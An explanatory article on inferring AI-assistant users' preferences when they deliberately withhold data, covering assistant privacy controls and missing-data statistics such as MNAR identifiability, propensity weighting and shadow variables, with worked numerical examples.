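# Inferring preferences when users deliberately withhold information from an AI assistant

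## What it means to withhold a signal from an assistant

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person who writes or speaks to it in ordinary language. The right answer to many requests, such as one for a restaurant recommendation, depends on what the user prefers. The assistant learns this from signals. A signal is any data from which an assistant could learn a user's preference, such as ratings, activity records, location, stored memory or answers to questions.

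Users can turn off many of these signals. Withholding is a user's deliberate choice not to provide one. The user's reason may be connected with what the missing data would have shown, so a method that treats the gap as an accident can reach wrong conclusions about the user. Treating the gap as a clue carries a different risk, because the method may then infer what the user wanted to keep from it.

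### How an assistant learns preferences

Most current assistants run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate more text. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), separates explicit preferences, which users specify directly, from implicit ones, which the system infers from behaviour or context. It describes personalisation as a loop in which the assistant collects data D about a user, estimates the user's preferences from D, chooses its next action partly on that estimate, and adds the user's reaction to D. Withholding removes part of D, but the assistant still estimates preferences from the rest and acts on that estimate.

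Explicit statements are informative, but Xu and colleagues note that users make few of them, so designers rely on behaviour. In a chat, behaviour includes what people write after they read an answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user's turns in 109 real conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later turns. Users rephrased a request, pointed out an error, asked for something the answer had left out or, rarely, offered praise. This feedback is a noisy signal; for example, some of the praise came from users whose improper request the model had failed to refuse.

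Memory carries information from one conversation to the next. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) presents a model that condenses long chat histories into about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and personalises its answers from that condensed memory alone. How well memory works depends on how the user revealed the preference. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) planted 1,000 preferences in simulated chat histories, each in three versions. For a pollen allergy, the user states it outright, asks for help with an email that mentions sneezing, or describes watery eyes on windy days without naming the allergy. Claude 4.6 Sonnet could recall 99.3% of the preferences that users stated outright, 49.0% of those they mentioned in passing and 80.4% of those it had to work out from behaviour. A second test used tasks where the same preference should matter, such as planning a picnic. Even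 the best systems acted on no more than about two thirds of the preferences they had recalled, so an answer that ignores a preference is poor evidence that the user withheld it.

An assistant can also ask. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, point out that no memory system can retrieve a preference the user never had reason to reveal. Answering a question takes some effort and discloses something personal, so they value a question by its expected benefit over all future tasks, minus a penalty for effort and disclosure. In their illustration, asking about a seat preference carries a penalty of 0.15 and knowing it improves each flight booking by 0.05, so the question is worth asking for four bookings but not for one. In their benchmark of simulated users, asking about everything scored 4.92 over ten tasks after penalties, compared with 6.29 for asking nothing.

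### What users can switch off

In late 2026, the companies' help pages described the following controls. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can turn off all memory or only its use of past chats. If they turn off only the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules what it derived from those chats for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats. Claude's users can pause memory, which keeps existing entries unused and adds no new ones, or reset it, which permanently deletes everything in it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Microsoft's Copilot has one switch for saved memories and another for data from Bing, Edge and MSN. Turning off saved memories does not delete the existing ones.

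Other controls cover a single conversation. A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories, and the user decides before the first message whether it may use existing ones. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. Claude's equivalent, the incognito chat, neither uses nor adds to memory, though Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says Claude can still read the personal preferences in the user's profile.

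In Gemini, the main control is a setting called Keep activity. When it is off, future chats do not appear in the user's activity, and Google does not use them to train its models unless the user sends feedback. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that the company still saves these chats for 72 hours. According to Google's page about the setting, turning it off also disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Calendar, Maps, Photos and several other services.

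According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT receives a device's location only if the user turns sharing on, but it may estimate a rough location from the IP address. Gemini always collects the user's general area. Users can revoke its permission for precise location, but Google warns that Gemini may still receive it from another Google service, such as Maps.

These switches differ in whether they stop collection, storage or use. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a fact but does not delete the source. Turning memory off does not stop what OpenAI describes as limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations. A company can therefore still store a signal that it does not use for personalisation.

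### Five kinds of gap

An empty field in a user's profile can have several histories.

1. The user never produced the signal. Someone who has only booked hotels through an assistant has given it no occasion to learn about aisle seats.
2. The signal is off by default. Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user opts in, and a user who never opened the settings has made no choice about it.
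3. The signal got lost by accident. In August 2026 Anthropic told users how to recover anything that Claude had forgotten in a move to a new memory system, and gave them until September 9 to export the old memory.
4. The user withheld it deliberately, by turning off a record, opening a temporary chat, revoking a permission or declining to answer.
5. A false value stands in its place. A VPN, which routes a user's internet traffic through another location, can lead ChatGPT to place that user in the wrong city. The field is then full, and the assistant has no gap to notice.

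A missing signal is a refusal only if the user deliberately withheld it, and it is often unclear from the data whether they did. A Gemini user who turns off Keep activity to stop human reviewers from using their chats to improve the service also loses the link to Google Calendar, even though they never refused to share their calendar. When the owner of a company's Claude account turns off memory for the organisation, members cannot turn it back on. Neither the Gemini user nor the members decided to withhold the missing signal. To study withholding, developers need to log which setting changed and who changed it.

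### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians handle the same problem in surveys with unanswered questions by adding an extra variable. Let Y, the value of interest, equal 1 for a user who prefers quiet evenings and 0 for one who does not. Let X stand for what the assistant observes about every user, such as the type of device. The extra variable is the missingness indicator R, which the assistant always observes. It equals 1 if the assistant observes Y and 0 if it does not.

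Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance of a gap is the same for everybody:

P(R = 0 | X, Y) = P(R = 0)

If a disk fault wipes the records of randomly chosen accounts, the remaining accounts are a fair sample of the whole.

Values are missing at random (MAR) when, given what the assistant observes, the chance of a gap does not depend on the value itself:

P(R = 0 | X, Y) = P(R = 0 | X)

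Suppose 40% of tablet users and 20% of phone users switch off a record, and that on each device, people who like quiet evenings and people who don't switch it off equally often. Phone users are then over-represented in the data. The assistant can correct for this by estimating the preference separately for each device and weighting the two estimates by the total number of users on each.

Values are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance of a gap depends on the hidden value even after the assistant has taken X into account:

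P(R = 0 | X, Y) ≠ P(R = 0 | X)

People who prefer quiet evenings might switch off the record more often than others with the same device, because a long list of ignored reminders embarrasses them. This form of MNAR, in which a value affects whether it is itself missing, is called self-censoring. Preferences and missing records can also be linked indirectly. People who share a home may like quiet evenings more, and may also switch off the record because others can see the screen. If the assistant doesn't know who shares a home, the preference and the missing records will be correlated even though neither causes the other.

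The word "random" is misleading here, since data withheld on purpose can still be missing at random (MAR) or even missing completely at random (MCAR). A user may turn off every record in every app on a principle that may have nothing to do with their evenings. Data lost by accident can also be missing not at random (MNAR). For example, a server that fails at nine at night loses the data of people who are active then. A user's deliberate choice is a reason to suspect MNAR, but it does not establish it.

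What an assistant can learn depends on which of these conditions holds. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind available would fix its value under the stated assumptions. As more people join, the assistant learns more precisely what those who leave the record on prefer, but those who switch it off add only blanks. Under MCAR, the preferences of people who switch it off are identified because they match those of people who leave it on. Under MAR, they are identified as long as every type of user in X includes some who share. Without an assumption of this sort, they are not identified, as the next section explains.

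### A worked example and two questions

In this invented example, an assistant with 1,000 users is meant to avoid disturbing those who prefer quiet evenings. It infers who they are from a record of how each user responds to evening reminders. The record is on until the user turns it off, as are Claude's memory on personal plans and Gemini's Keep activity for adults.

| | Users | Prefer quiet evenings |
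|---|---|---|
| Sharers (record left on) | 700 | 420 |
| Withholders (record switched off) | 300 | unknown |
| All users | 1,000 | unknown |

For simplicity, suppose the record shows each sharer's preference without error and that all 300 withholders acted on purpose. Among sharers, 60% prefer quiet.

One evening the assistant has a reminder for one of the 300. If it guesses whether this person prefers quiet, it is making an inference about the content of the hidden value. If the gaps were MCAR, the sharers' 60% would carry over and about 180 of the 300 would prefer quiet. The true number is higher if people who like quiet are more likely to switch the record off, and lower if those who switch it off are mostly people embarrassed about being out every night.

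The assistant can also infer something about the user's wishes from the refusal, namely that the person does not want this information known or used. The evidence for this limited conclusion is much more direct, since each of the 300 took a step that stopped the record, and the conclusion is the same whether or not they like quiet. This conclusion leaves open how far the wish extends, because someone who objects to a running record might not mind a plain question.

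An assistant can respect a user's wish to withhold something without inferring what it is. Wang and colleagues' system stops asking about a field once the user refuses to share it, and its instructions forbid the model to guess the value. If a later task depends on that field, the system averages over the possible values. However, their simulated users refuse based on labels on the attribute, such as high sensitivity, not on the answer they would have given. A refusal in that benchmark therefore gives no information about the answer, and the system loses no accuracy by not using it as evidence. Real users may refuse because of the answer, in which case an assistant that used their refusals as evidence could guess better, but it would be learning what they had asked it not to learn.

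## Why the observed data cannot reveal what was withheld

In the evening-reminder example, the assistant observes the preferences of 700 sharers, 60% of whom want quiet evenings. It also observes that 300 other people switched the record off. Very different preferences among those 300 would produce exactly the same data, so a developer cannot learn what they prefer just by collecting more data or training a better model.

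### Two ways to split the joint distribution

The joint distribution P(Y, R) gives the proportion of users with each combination of preference (Y = 1 for quiet evenings) and sharing (R = 1 for sharers). The formulas here omit observed features X, such as device type, because the same reasoning applies within each group of users with the same X.

Statisticians usually write this distribution as a product of two factors. *Missing data in ecology*, a review of methods for incomplete data, describes the two most common ways to do so. A selection model multiplies the preferences of all users by the chance of sharing at each preference:

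P(Y, R) = P(Y) × P(R | Y)

A pattern-mixture model multiplies the size of each group, sharers and withholders, by the preferences within that group:

P(Y, R) = P(R) × P(Y | R)

The two products are always equal, but the pattern-mixture model makes it easier to see what is missing. The assistant observes that 70% of users share and 30% withhold, which gives P(R), and that 60% of sharers want quiet, which gives P(Y = 1 | R = 1). It never observes P(Y = 1 | R = 0), the proportion of withholders who want quiet. Statisticians call the distribution of the unseen values the extrapolation distribution. *Nonparametric Pattern-Mixture Models for Inference with Missing Data* (2019) describes an identifying assumption as a rule for constructing this distribution from the observed data.

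In the selection model, the assistant observes neither factor separately. P(Y) covers all 1,000 users, including the withholders. P(R | Y) includes the probability that a person who wants quiet shares, which the assistant cannot calculate without knowing how many withholders want quiet. It observes only the product of the two factors for sharers, which is 0.42 for those who want quiet and 0.28 for those who do not. *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) makes the general point that the observed data determine the sharers' part of the joint distribution, while determining the rest requires further assumptions.

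### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose 60% of users who share their preference want quiet. The observed data would be the same whether 60% or 90% of users who withhold it want quiet.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Withholders who want quiet | 180 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| All users who want quiet | 600 of 1,000 | 690 of 1,000 |
| Chance of sharing, if the user wants quiet | 420/600 = 0.70 | 420/690 ≈ 0.61 |
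| Chance of sharing, if the user does not | 280/400 = 0.70 | 280/310 ≈ 0.90 |
| Observed: sharers who want quiet | 420 | 420 |
| Observed: sharers who do not | 280 | 280 |
| Observed: withholders | 300 | 300 |

In world A the data are missing completely at random (MCAR), since everyone shares with probability 0.70. In world B people self-censor: those who want quiet are more likely to switch the record off. An assistant that sends a reminder to all 300 withholders disturbs 180 people in world A and 270 in world B.

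The last three rows contain everything the assistant can observe, and they are the same in both worlds. Each new user has a 0.42 probability of being a sharer who wants quiet, 0.28 of being a sharer who does not, and 0.30 of being a withholder. Data from a billion users would let the assistant estimate these probabilities almost perfectly, but would not help it tell which world it is in. Someone who thought the two worlds were equally likely before seeing the data should still think so afterwards.

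Many other worlds fit equally well. Let q be the proportion of withholders who want quiet. The chances of sharing that reproduce the data are then:

P(R = 1 | Y = 1) = 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.30q)

P(R = 1 | Y = 0) = 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.30(1 − q))

Both formulas give valid probabilities for every q from 0 to 1. The selection model has three unknowns, namely the proportion of all users who want quiet and the two chances of sharing. The data supply only two independent numbers, because the three observed proportions must add up to 1.

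Extra features do not remove the problem. If the assistant also observes each user's device, the same arithmetic applies separately to tablet users and phone users, which leaves two unknown proportions of withholders instead of one.

### The general result

Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, study such problems with causal graphs. Each graph shows the variables, including the missingness indicators, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first affects the second. They call a quantity recoverable if some procedure converges on its true value as the sample grows. The procedure must work for every distribution of observed data that the assumptions allow, provided that each combination of values has some chance of being observed.

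Mohan and Pearl's main example is a school study in which some students do not reveal their weight. If older teenagers refuse out of rebellion, age causes the missing data, and the school knows every student's age. The researchers can then estimate obesity at each age from the students who answered and combine the estimates. If obese students instead refuse because they are embarrassed, the causal graph has an arrow from obesity to its own missingness indicator. Mohan and Pearl show that the joint distribution of age, gender and obesity is then not recoverable, whatever the sample size or method. They give a similar example in which very rich and very poor people hide their incomes.

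*Full Law Identification in Graphical Models of Missing Data* (Nabi, Bhattacharya and Shpitser, 2020) establishes exactly when the joint distribution of all values and all missingness indicators can be identified. If the graph has no hidden common causes, and every pattern of missingness is possible whatever the values are, only two structures prevent identification. One is self-censoring, and the other occurs when a variable's value and its own missingness both affect whether a second variable is missing. The paper also proves that identification fails when an unobserved factor affects both a value and its missingness, as in the earlier case of people who share a home.

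More recent work has not overturned this. Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"*, state that graphical models with self-censoring are never nonparametrically identified. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) calls the same structure self-masking and cites a recoverability theorem that assumes it is absent.

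In this literature, "nonparametrically" means that the only assumptions are those the graph expresses about which variables affect which, so each variable may depend on its causes in any way. The result leaves open whether further assumptions could identify the hidden preferences. An analyst might restrict the mathematical form of the relationships, or use an additional variable with suitable properties, as the next section explains. For instance, Li, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *A self-censoring model for multivariate nonignorable nonmonotone missing data*, identify a model with several self-censored variables by assuming that those variables are closely enough related to one another. They also point out that a fully specified mathematical form does not guarantee identification.

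Such assumptions can allow identification without being true. In their 2025 response, Nabi and colleagues ask whether analysts adopt some of them because they believe them or only to achieve identification. They think realistic models would include unobserved common causes of the kind that prevents identification.

### Assumptions inside common methods

Many standard methods produce an estimate for withholders anyway. Each does so by supplying the missing factor, often without stating it.

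Imputation fills each gap with a value predicted from the observed data. Multiple imputation, a popular version, repeats the process with random draws, and analysts use the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. Mohan and Pearl note that both multiple imputation and standard maximum-likelihood estimation rely on values being missing at random (MAR). In the reminder example, imputation would label about 180 of the 300 withholders as wanting quiet, which is the answer for world A. The results of multiple imputation would cluster within several percentage points of 60% even if the true figure were 90%, because the spread does not include uncertainty about whether values are MAR.

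Training only on sharers relies on the same assumption. The model learns P(Y | X, R = 1), and the developer applies it to people with R = 0. A test on other sharers will not expose the error. A model that predicts "quiet" for everyone is correct for 60% of sharers in both worlds. It is correct for 60% of withholders in world A and 90% in world B, and it would be correct for only 20% if most withholders went out every night.

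A large neural network can fit the sharers' preferences more closely, including complicated interactions between features. But training compares predictions with known answers, and there are none for withholders. The network's predictions for them depend on how its design and training procedure lead it to extend patterns from sharers. Adding R as an input does not help, since R equals 1 in every example with a known answer.

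A developer can instead model preferences and sharing together. *A Bayesian Approach for Nonignorable Dropout in Bivariate Longitudinal Models* (2026) avoids specifying such a joint distribution directly because doing so would identify the extrapolation distribution through assumptions that are difficult to check. *An exploration of the missing data mechanism*, for example, analyses an internet-based trial to help people stop smoking, using a selection model in which the outcome could affect whether it was observed. The model would not have been identifiable with a free parameter for every combination of outcome and missingness. The researchers could estimate the outcome's effect on missingness only because they assumed that the influences were linear and did not interact. The estimate was 1.561 with a standard error of 3.535, which is compatible with a strong effect in either direction.

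### Chosen songs and random songs

Recommender systems, which predict what a person will like from past ratings, had this problem well before language-model assistants. Most users rate only a small fraction of the available items, and early methods treated the other ratings as missing at random. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) tested this assumption with users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, in August and September 2006. Its main analysis covers 5,400 people who had already rated at least ten of the songs in the study.

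In a survey of their habits, 64.85% of users said that their preferences affected whether they rated a song. Users reported rating songs more often when they had strong opinions about them. About 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

Each user then rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among these ratings than among those the same people had chosen to give. Changes of mind do not explain the difference, because across all 35,786 participants in the study, about 1,700 ratings were for songs the user had already rated, and the old and new ratings agreed well.

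Marlin and colleagues compared the two sets and estimated that the ordinary data included ratings for 1.4% of the songs a user would give one star and 22.5% of those the user would give five. This is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which most people said they very often rated songs they hated. A likely reason is that LaunchCast adjusted each station to its listener's taste, so people seldom heard songs they hated. The percentages therefore reflect both what the service played and what users chose to reveal, and only the survey addresses that choice directly.

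The random ratings also showed how much the wrong assumption reduced accuracy. A model that assumed MAR missed the ratings of random songs by an average of 1.21 stars. A model that used the estimated percentages missed by 0.71, about 40% less. The researchers had calculated those percentages from the random ratings of just 400 other users. When the model instead learned the percentages from the ordinary data, with the earlier estimates as a prior, it was still more accurate than the MAR model, but its error was well above 0.71. It tended to infer that almost all missing ratings were two stars.

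### Weighting by propensity

Propensity weighting, a common correction for gaps in ratings, counts each observed value 1/propensity times, where the propensity is the probability that the system observes the value. In the earlier MAR example, where 60% of tablet users and 80% of phone users share, each tablet user who shares counts as 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 people and each phone user who shares counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weighted average then converges on the true average for all users.

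With self-censoring, the weight must also depend on the preference itself. In world A, every sharer should count as 1/0.70 ≈ 1.43 people, and the 420 who want quiet then represent 600. In world B, those who want quiet should count as 690/420 ≈ 1.64 people and the others as 310/280 ≈ 1.11, so the same 420 represent 690. To choose between these weights, the assistant would have to know how many withholders want quiet, which is what it is trying to estimate. If it calculates the propensity without using preferences, it gets 0.70 for everyone and returns world A's answer in both worlds. Nabi and colleagues express the dependence in a formula, which in this example reads:

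P(Y) = P(Y, R = 1) / P(R = 1 | Y)

The assistant observes the numerator, so P(Y) is identified exactly when the denominator is.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) took language-model answers that GPT-4 had already scored, hid the scores and simulated users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on some of them. By GPT-4's scores, 62.5% of the answers were good. When the chance of a click depended only on the topic, weighting the clicks by topic gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of that figure. They then made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones. The plain average of the clicks fell to 26%, and weighting by topic raised it only to 38%.

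In work on recommender systems, researchers have mostly obtained the missing denominator from randomly assigned items. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Counterfactual Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Feedback*, did this for several existing methods by applying Bayes' rule:

P(R = 1 | Y) = P(Y | R = 1) × P(R = 1) / P(Y)

Ordinary data supply every term on the right-hand side of the equation except P(Y), which was estimated from 5% of the random ratings. The paper also proposes CVIB, a method that needs no random ratings for training. It penalises a model whose predictions differ too much between observed and unobserved items. On the random Yahoo songs, basic propensity weighting reduced the squared error of a simple model from 0.249 to 0.226, and CVIB reduced it to 0.167. With a neural model, propensity weighting did better, with an error of 0.178 compared with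 0.282 for CVIB.

CVIB does not avoid the identification problem. Its derivation assumes that an outcome is independent of whether the system observes it. This conflicts with the paper's opening example, in which users tend to rate the items they like. The method may still predict well on a particular dataset, but only ratings of randomly chosen items, which Wang and colleagues used for their tests, can confirm that it does.

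### Feedback on language models

Developers now train language models on ordinary users' reactions, and most answers get none. A person who skips the thumbs-up button usually isn't withholding anything on purpose. But whether people react can still depend on what they thought of the answer, so the statistical problem is the same as with deliberate withholding.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes Meta AI, a chatbot whose users can mark an answer with a "Love" reaction. The researchers used a million examples to train a reward model, which scores answers so that a language model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to answers that rightly refused a request, because users rarely react warmly to refusals. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly. The researchers kept them in and used a separate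 reward model for safety.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct for users' silence. In their model, a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is also inclined to copy that sort of answer. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates how likely each condition is from the request and the answer. On three datasets with simulated copying, it predicted the hidden preferences better than a model that treated every uncopied answer as disliked. The proportion of variance explained was 0.31 rather than 0.12 on one dataset, 0.52 rather than 0.15 on another and 0.79 rather than 0.55 on the third.

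Wang and colleagues prove the "unbiased" in their title only for the case where the estimated probabilities are already correct, and their formula treats liking and copying as independent given the content. Even if they are independent, the logs show only the product of the two probabilities. If users copy 12% of a certain kind of answer, they may like 60% and copy a fifth of those, or like 20% and copy three fifths of those. The method has to separate these cases through the patterns its networks learn most easily.

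Morandi and Viswanathan explicitly address the same ambiguity. For each topic, they count how many answers received a click and how many of those clicks were positive. As in the reminder example, these counts are not enough to determine the three unknowns: the proportion of good answers, the response rate of satisfied users and the response rate of dissatisfied users. One of their models, which assumed that the two response rates were equal, estimated that 36% of answers were good, with a 95% interval from 33% to 40%. The true value was 62.5%, and the model's interval did not contain it in any of 50 simulated repetitions. Three other models' estimates were also wrong, by 22 to 33 percentage points.

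The model that worked had the same unknowns, plus prior beliefs that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied ones about 2.5 times as often, with wide uncertainty around both figures. Its estimate was 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%, and its interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions. The usual way to choose between models is to compare how well they predict the observed data, here the clicks, and on that test it was practically tied with the model that assumed equal response rates.

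The model's accuracy therefore came mostly from its prior beliefs, which suited this test unusually well. Morandi and Viswanathan had calibrated the 7% figure on their own simulator, which gave satisfied users response rates between 2% and 12%. When they changed the simulation so that satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click, the model with the prior beliefs was off by 12.5 percentage points, while the plain average of the clicks was off by 2.5.

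## What added information can settle the question

The data in the reminder example are consistent with any proportion of quiet-lovers among the 300 withholders, so estimating that proportion requires further assumptions or data. Researchers have used assumptions about why people withhold, additional variables, experiments, and limited data that withholders agree to give.

### Assuming that a value does not affect its own disclosure

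Malinsky, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Semiparametric Inference for Non-monotone Missing-Not-at-Random Data*, study datasets in which several variables have gaps. They assume "no self-censoring", which for each variable Yᵢ and its missingness indicator Rᵢ means:

Rᵢ is independent of Yᵢ, given all the other variables and their missingness indicators

A user's decision to hide the evening record may then depend on other preferences, including ones the user also hides, but not on the evening preference itself once those others are fixed.

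Suppose the assistant also keeps an alarm log, which users can switch off separately. Among users who share the log, the assistant can see how often early and late risers share the evening record. It can then weight the sharers as in the earlier example of tablets and phones, with early rising in place of the device. It can use the evening record to do the same for the alarm log. Under no self-censoring, the association between the decisions to hide each record does not vary with the preferences, so the assistant can determine it from the number of users who hide both. If the evening record is the only variable, no self-censoring reduces to MCAR.

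Malinsky and colleagues prove that the assumption identifies the full joint distribution if everyone has some chance of sharing everything. The method needs users who hide one record while sharing the rest, so it fails if a single switch hides every record at once. The assumption places no restriction on the observed data, so no dataset can disprove it. If it is false for even one variable, the impossibility result in the previous section applies.

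Deliberate withholding often makes this assumption false. Li and colleagues give the examples of smokers who leave their habit off an insurance application and voters who will not tell a pollster whom they support. *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data* (Xie, Xue and Wang, 2026) describes a case where the assumption is plausible. Doctors who suspect Alzheimer's disease decide whether to order a lumbar puncture based on earlier examinations and the patient's wishes, and cannot react to biomarker levels that nobody has measured yet. A user who hides a preference, by contrast, usually knows what it is and can react to it. The assumption is easier to believe for signals that disappear as a side effect, as in the earlier example of the Gemini user's calendar.

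### Shadow variables

A shadow variable is an observed variable that is related to the hidden value but, among people with the same hidden value, is unrelated to whether they withhold it. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such a variable to identify the full distribution, even when people self-censor.

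Suppose the assistant asked all 1,000 users at setup whether to mute notifications after 9 p.m. Let Z equal 1 for those who said yes.

| | Users | Said yes at setup |
|---|---|---|
| Sharers who want quiet | 420 | 336 (80%) |
| Sharers who do not | 280 | 84 (30%) |
| Withholders | 300 | 225 (75%) |

The shadow-variable assumption is that these rates of 80% and 30% also hold among withholders. If p is the proportion of withholders who want quiet, then:

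0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.75

The solution is p = 0.9, so 270 of the 300 want quiet, as in world B of the previous section. In world A, where 60% of withholders want quiet, only 60% of them would have said yes at setup. The setup answer therefore distinguishes the two worlds, which the evening record alone could not do.

The calculation works because 80% and 30% differ. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) notes that a yes-or-no shadow variable is enough for a yes-or-no outcome, while a continuous outcome needs a continuous shadow variable and further conditions. An outcome with several levels, such as a star rating, needs a shadow variable with at least as many levels.

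The data can sometimes refute the assumption. If 90% of withholders had said yes, the equation would give p = 1.2, which is impossible. But a possible value of p does not confirm the assumption. Cautious people might be more likely both to mute notifications and to switch off records. If 90% of the withholders who want quiet and 52.5% of the other withholders had said yes, then 75% of all withholders would have said yes even if only 60% wanted quiet, and the equation would still give 90%. To find the error, the developer would need the withholders' actual preferences. An experiment described below had this information because it recorded the answers of people who later refused.

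A weak relationship between Z and the preference makes the estimate imprecise. With the numbers in the table, the 95% interval for p extends about 12 percentage points either side of 90%. If the rates at setup had been 60% and 50% instead of 80% and 30%, the interval would extend about 70 points either side, and the assistant would need roughly 34 times as many users to regain the original precision. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) shows that the hidden quantity can remain identified however weak the relationship is, but the range of values the data cannot reject widens without limit as the relationship weakens.

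Large samples can also contain less information than they seem to, because a few heavily weighted people dominate the estimate. In one of Bücker's simulations, two million weighted observations theoretically contained as much information as about 96,000 equally weighted ones. His estimates of this figure from three simulated samples were 88,000, 110,000 and 18,000.

Finding a valid shadow variable is often harder than doing the calculation. Bücker re-examined a credit-scoring study and found no valid shadow variable in it. A lender observes repayment only for the applicants it accepts, and it chooses them using the characteristics that predict repayment. Those characteristics therefore directly affect whose repayment data is missing. If an assistant used a model of evening preferences to decide which users to ask about their evenings, every feature in that model would have the same problem.

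Other sources offer possible substitutes. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) suggests using a parent's report as a shadow variable for a teacher's missing assessment of a child. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026), which studies sequences of decisions, uses the situation after each action as a shadow variable for an unreported reward. For an assistant, the shadow variable might be whether a user who did not rate a reminder completed the task. This would be valid only if, among users who liked the reminder equally, those who completed the task were as likely to rate it as those who did not.

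Text can also provide the added information. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) used language models to estimate each customer's satisfaction from customer-service chats. They assume that among customers with the same true satisfaction, the model's estimate is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. The method doesn't require the estimate to be accurate or to have enough levels to identify the average rating, so it gives a range instead of a single figure. In partly simulated experiments with real dialogues, these ranges were about 89% narrower than ranges calculated without the chats. The researchers also checked their assumption and found that, once they accounted for the actual rating, the model's estimates added little or nothing to predictions of who would leave one. A company cannot repeat that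 check for customers whose ratings it never received.

### Randomising the request

A developer can create a variable that changes which users share information, instead of looking for one that predicts the preference. *Discussion of "Causal and counterfactual views of missing data models"* (2025) defines an instrumental variable for missing data as an observed cause of missingness that is unrelated to the outcome, given the measured characteristics. A randomly assigned incentive to share is a natural candidate because who receives it doesn't depend on users' existing preferences.

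In a hypothetical second group of 1,000 users from the same population, the assistant shows a message explaining why the evening record is useful, and 800 users share it, compared with 700 in the first group. Of those 800, 504 (63%) want quiet. Without the message, between 42% and 72% of all users could want quiet, depending on what the withholders want. With it, the range is 50.4% to 70.4%. Both ranges must contain the same true figure, because the message changes which users share without changing their preferences.

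To get a single figure, the developer needs another assumption. One option is that withholders differ from sharers by the same amount, d, with and without the message. The proportion of all users who want quiet is then:

0.60 + 0.30d = 0.63 + 0.20d

This gives d = 0.30, so 69% of all users and 90% of the original withholders want quiet. But the same counts could arise if only 60% of the 200 people who still refused wanted quiet, which would make the overall figure 62.4%. *Difference-in-differences Design with Outcomes Missing Not at Random* (2024) describes a similar assumption about changes over time, bias homogeneity, as the core assumption of its method. Randomising the message does not make the assumption true, since people who refuse twice may have unusually strong reasons.

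Some people refused an HIV test in a household survey in Mochudi, Botswana. The survey assigned interviewers at random, and their characteristics could affect whether someone agreed to the test but were unlikely to affect whether that person had HIV. *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random* (2025) uses those characteristics as instruments and finds considerable bias in estimates that leave out untested people.

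Repeated requests can serve the same purpose. Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024), in *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses*, show how to use them as instruments when researchers record each person's requests and responses over time. Randomising the total number of requests is not enough if people's willingness to respond depends on time. An assistant that logged every permission request and its result would have similar data.

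However, the change in response can be small. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports a survey of professors that randomised incentives and reminders. About 1.9% of those who received neither completed it, compared with about 4.5% of those who received both incentives and both reminders. Reminders had a much larger effect than incentives. Even in the second group, more than 95% did not complete the survey, so any conclusion about nonrespondents depends heavily on the added assumption.

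Randomised incentives can also help to check a shadow variable. *Causal Inference With Outcome-Dependent Missingness And Self-Censoring* (Chen, Malinsky and Bhattacharya, 2023) is about estimating a treatment's effect on an outcome that people may hide because of its value. In its example, some people choose to join a sex-education programme, and a later survey asks about condom use. Joining the programme is a valid shadow variable if, after adjusting for the right background characteristics, it is related to answering the survey only through condom use. Nobody can check this directly without knowing the condom use of people who did not answer.

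In an indirect test, researchers randomly offer some people an incentive to answer, then look only at those who answered. If both the incentive and the programme directly affected answering, they would be correlated among respondents, even among those with the same condom use. For example, people who answered without an incentive might more often be those whom the programme had made willing to talk. Finding no correlation supports using the programme as a shadow variable. Further tests check whether the researchers have accounted for background characteristics that affect both joining the programme and the outcome.

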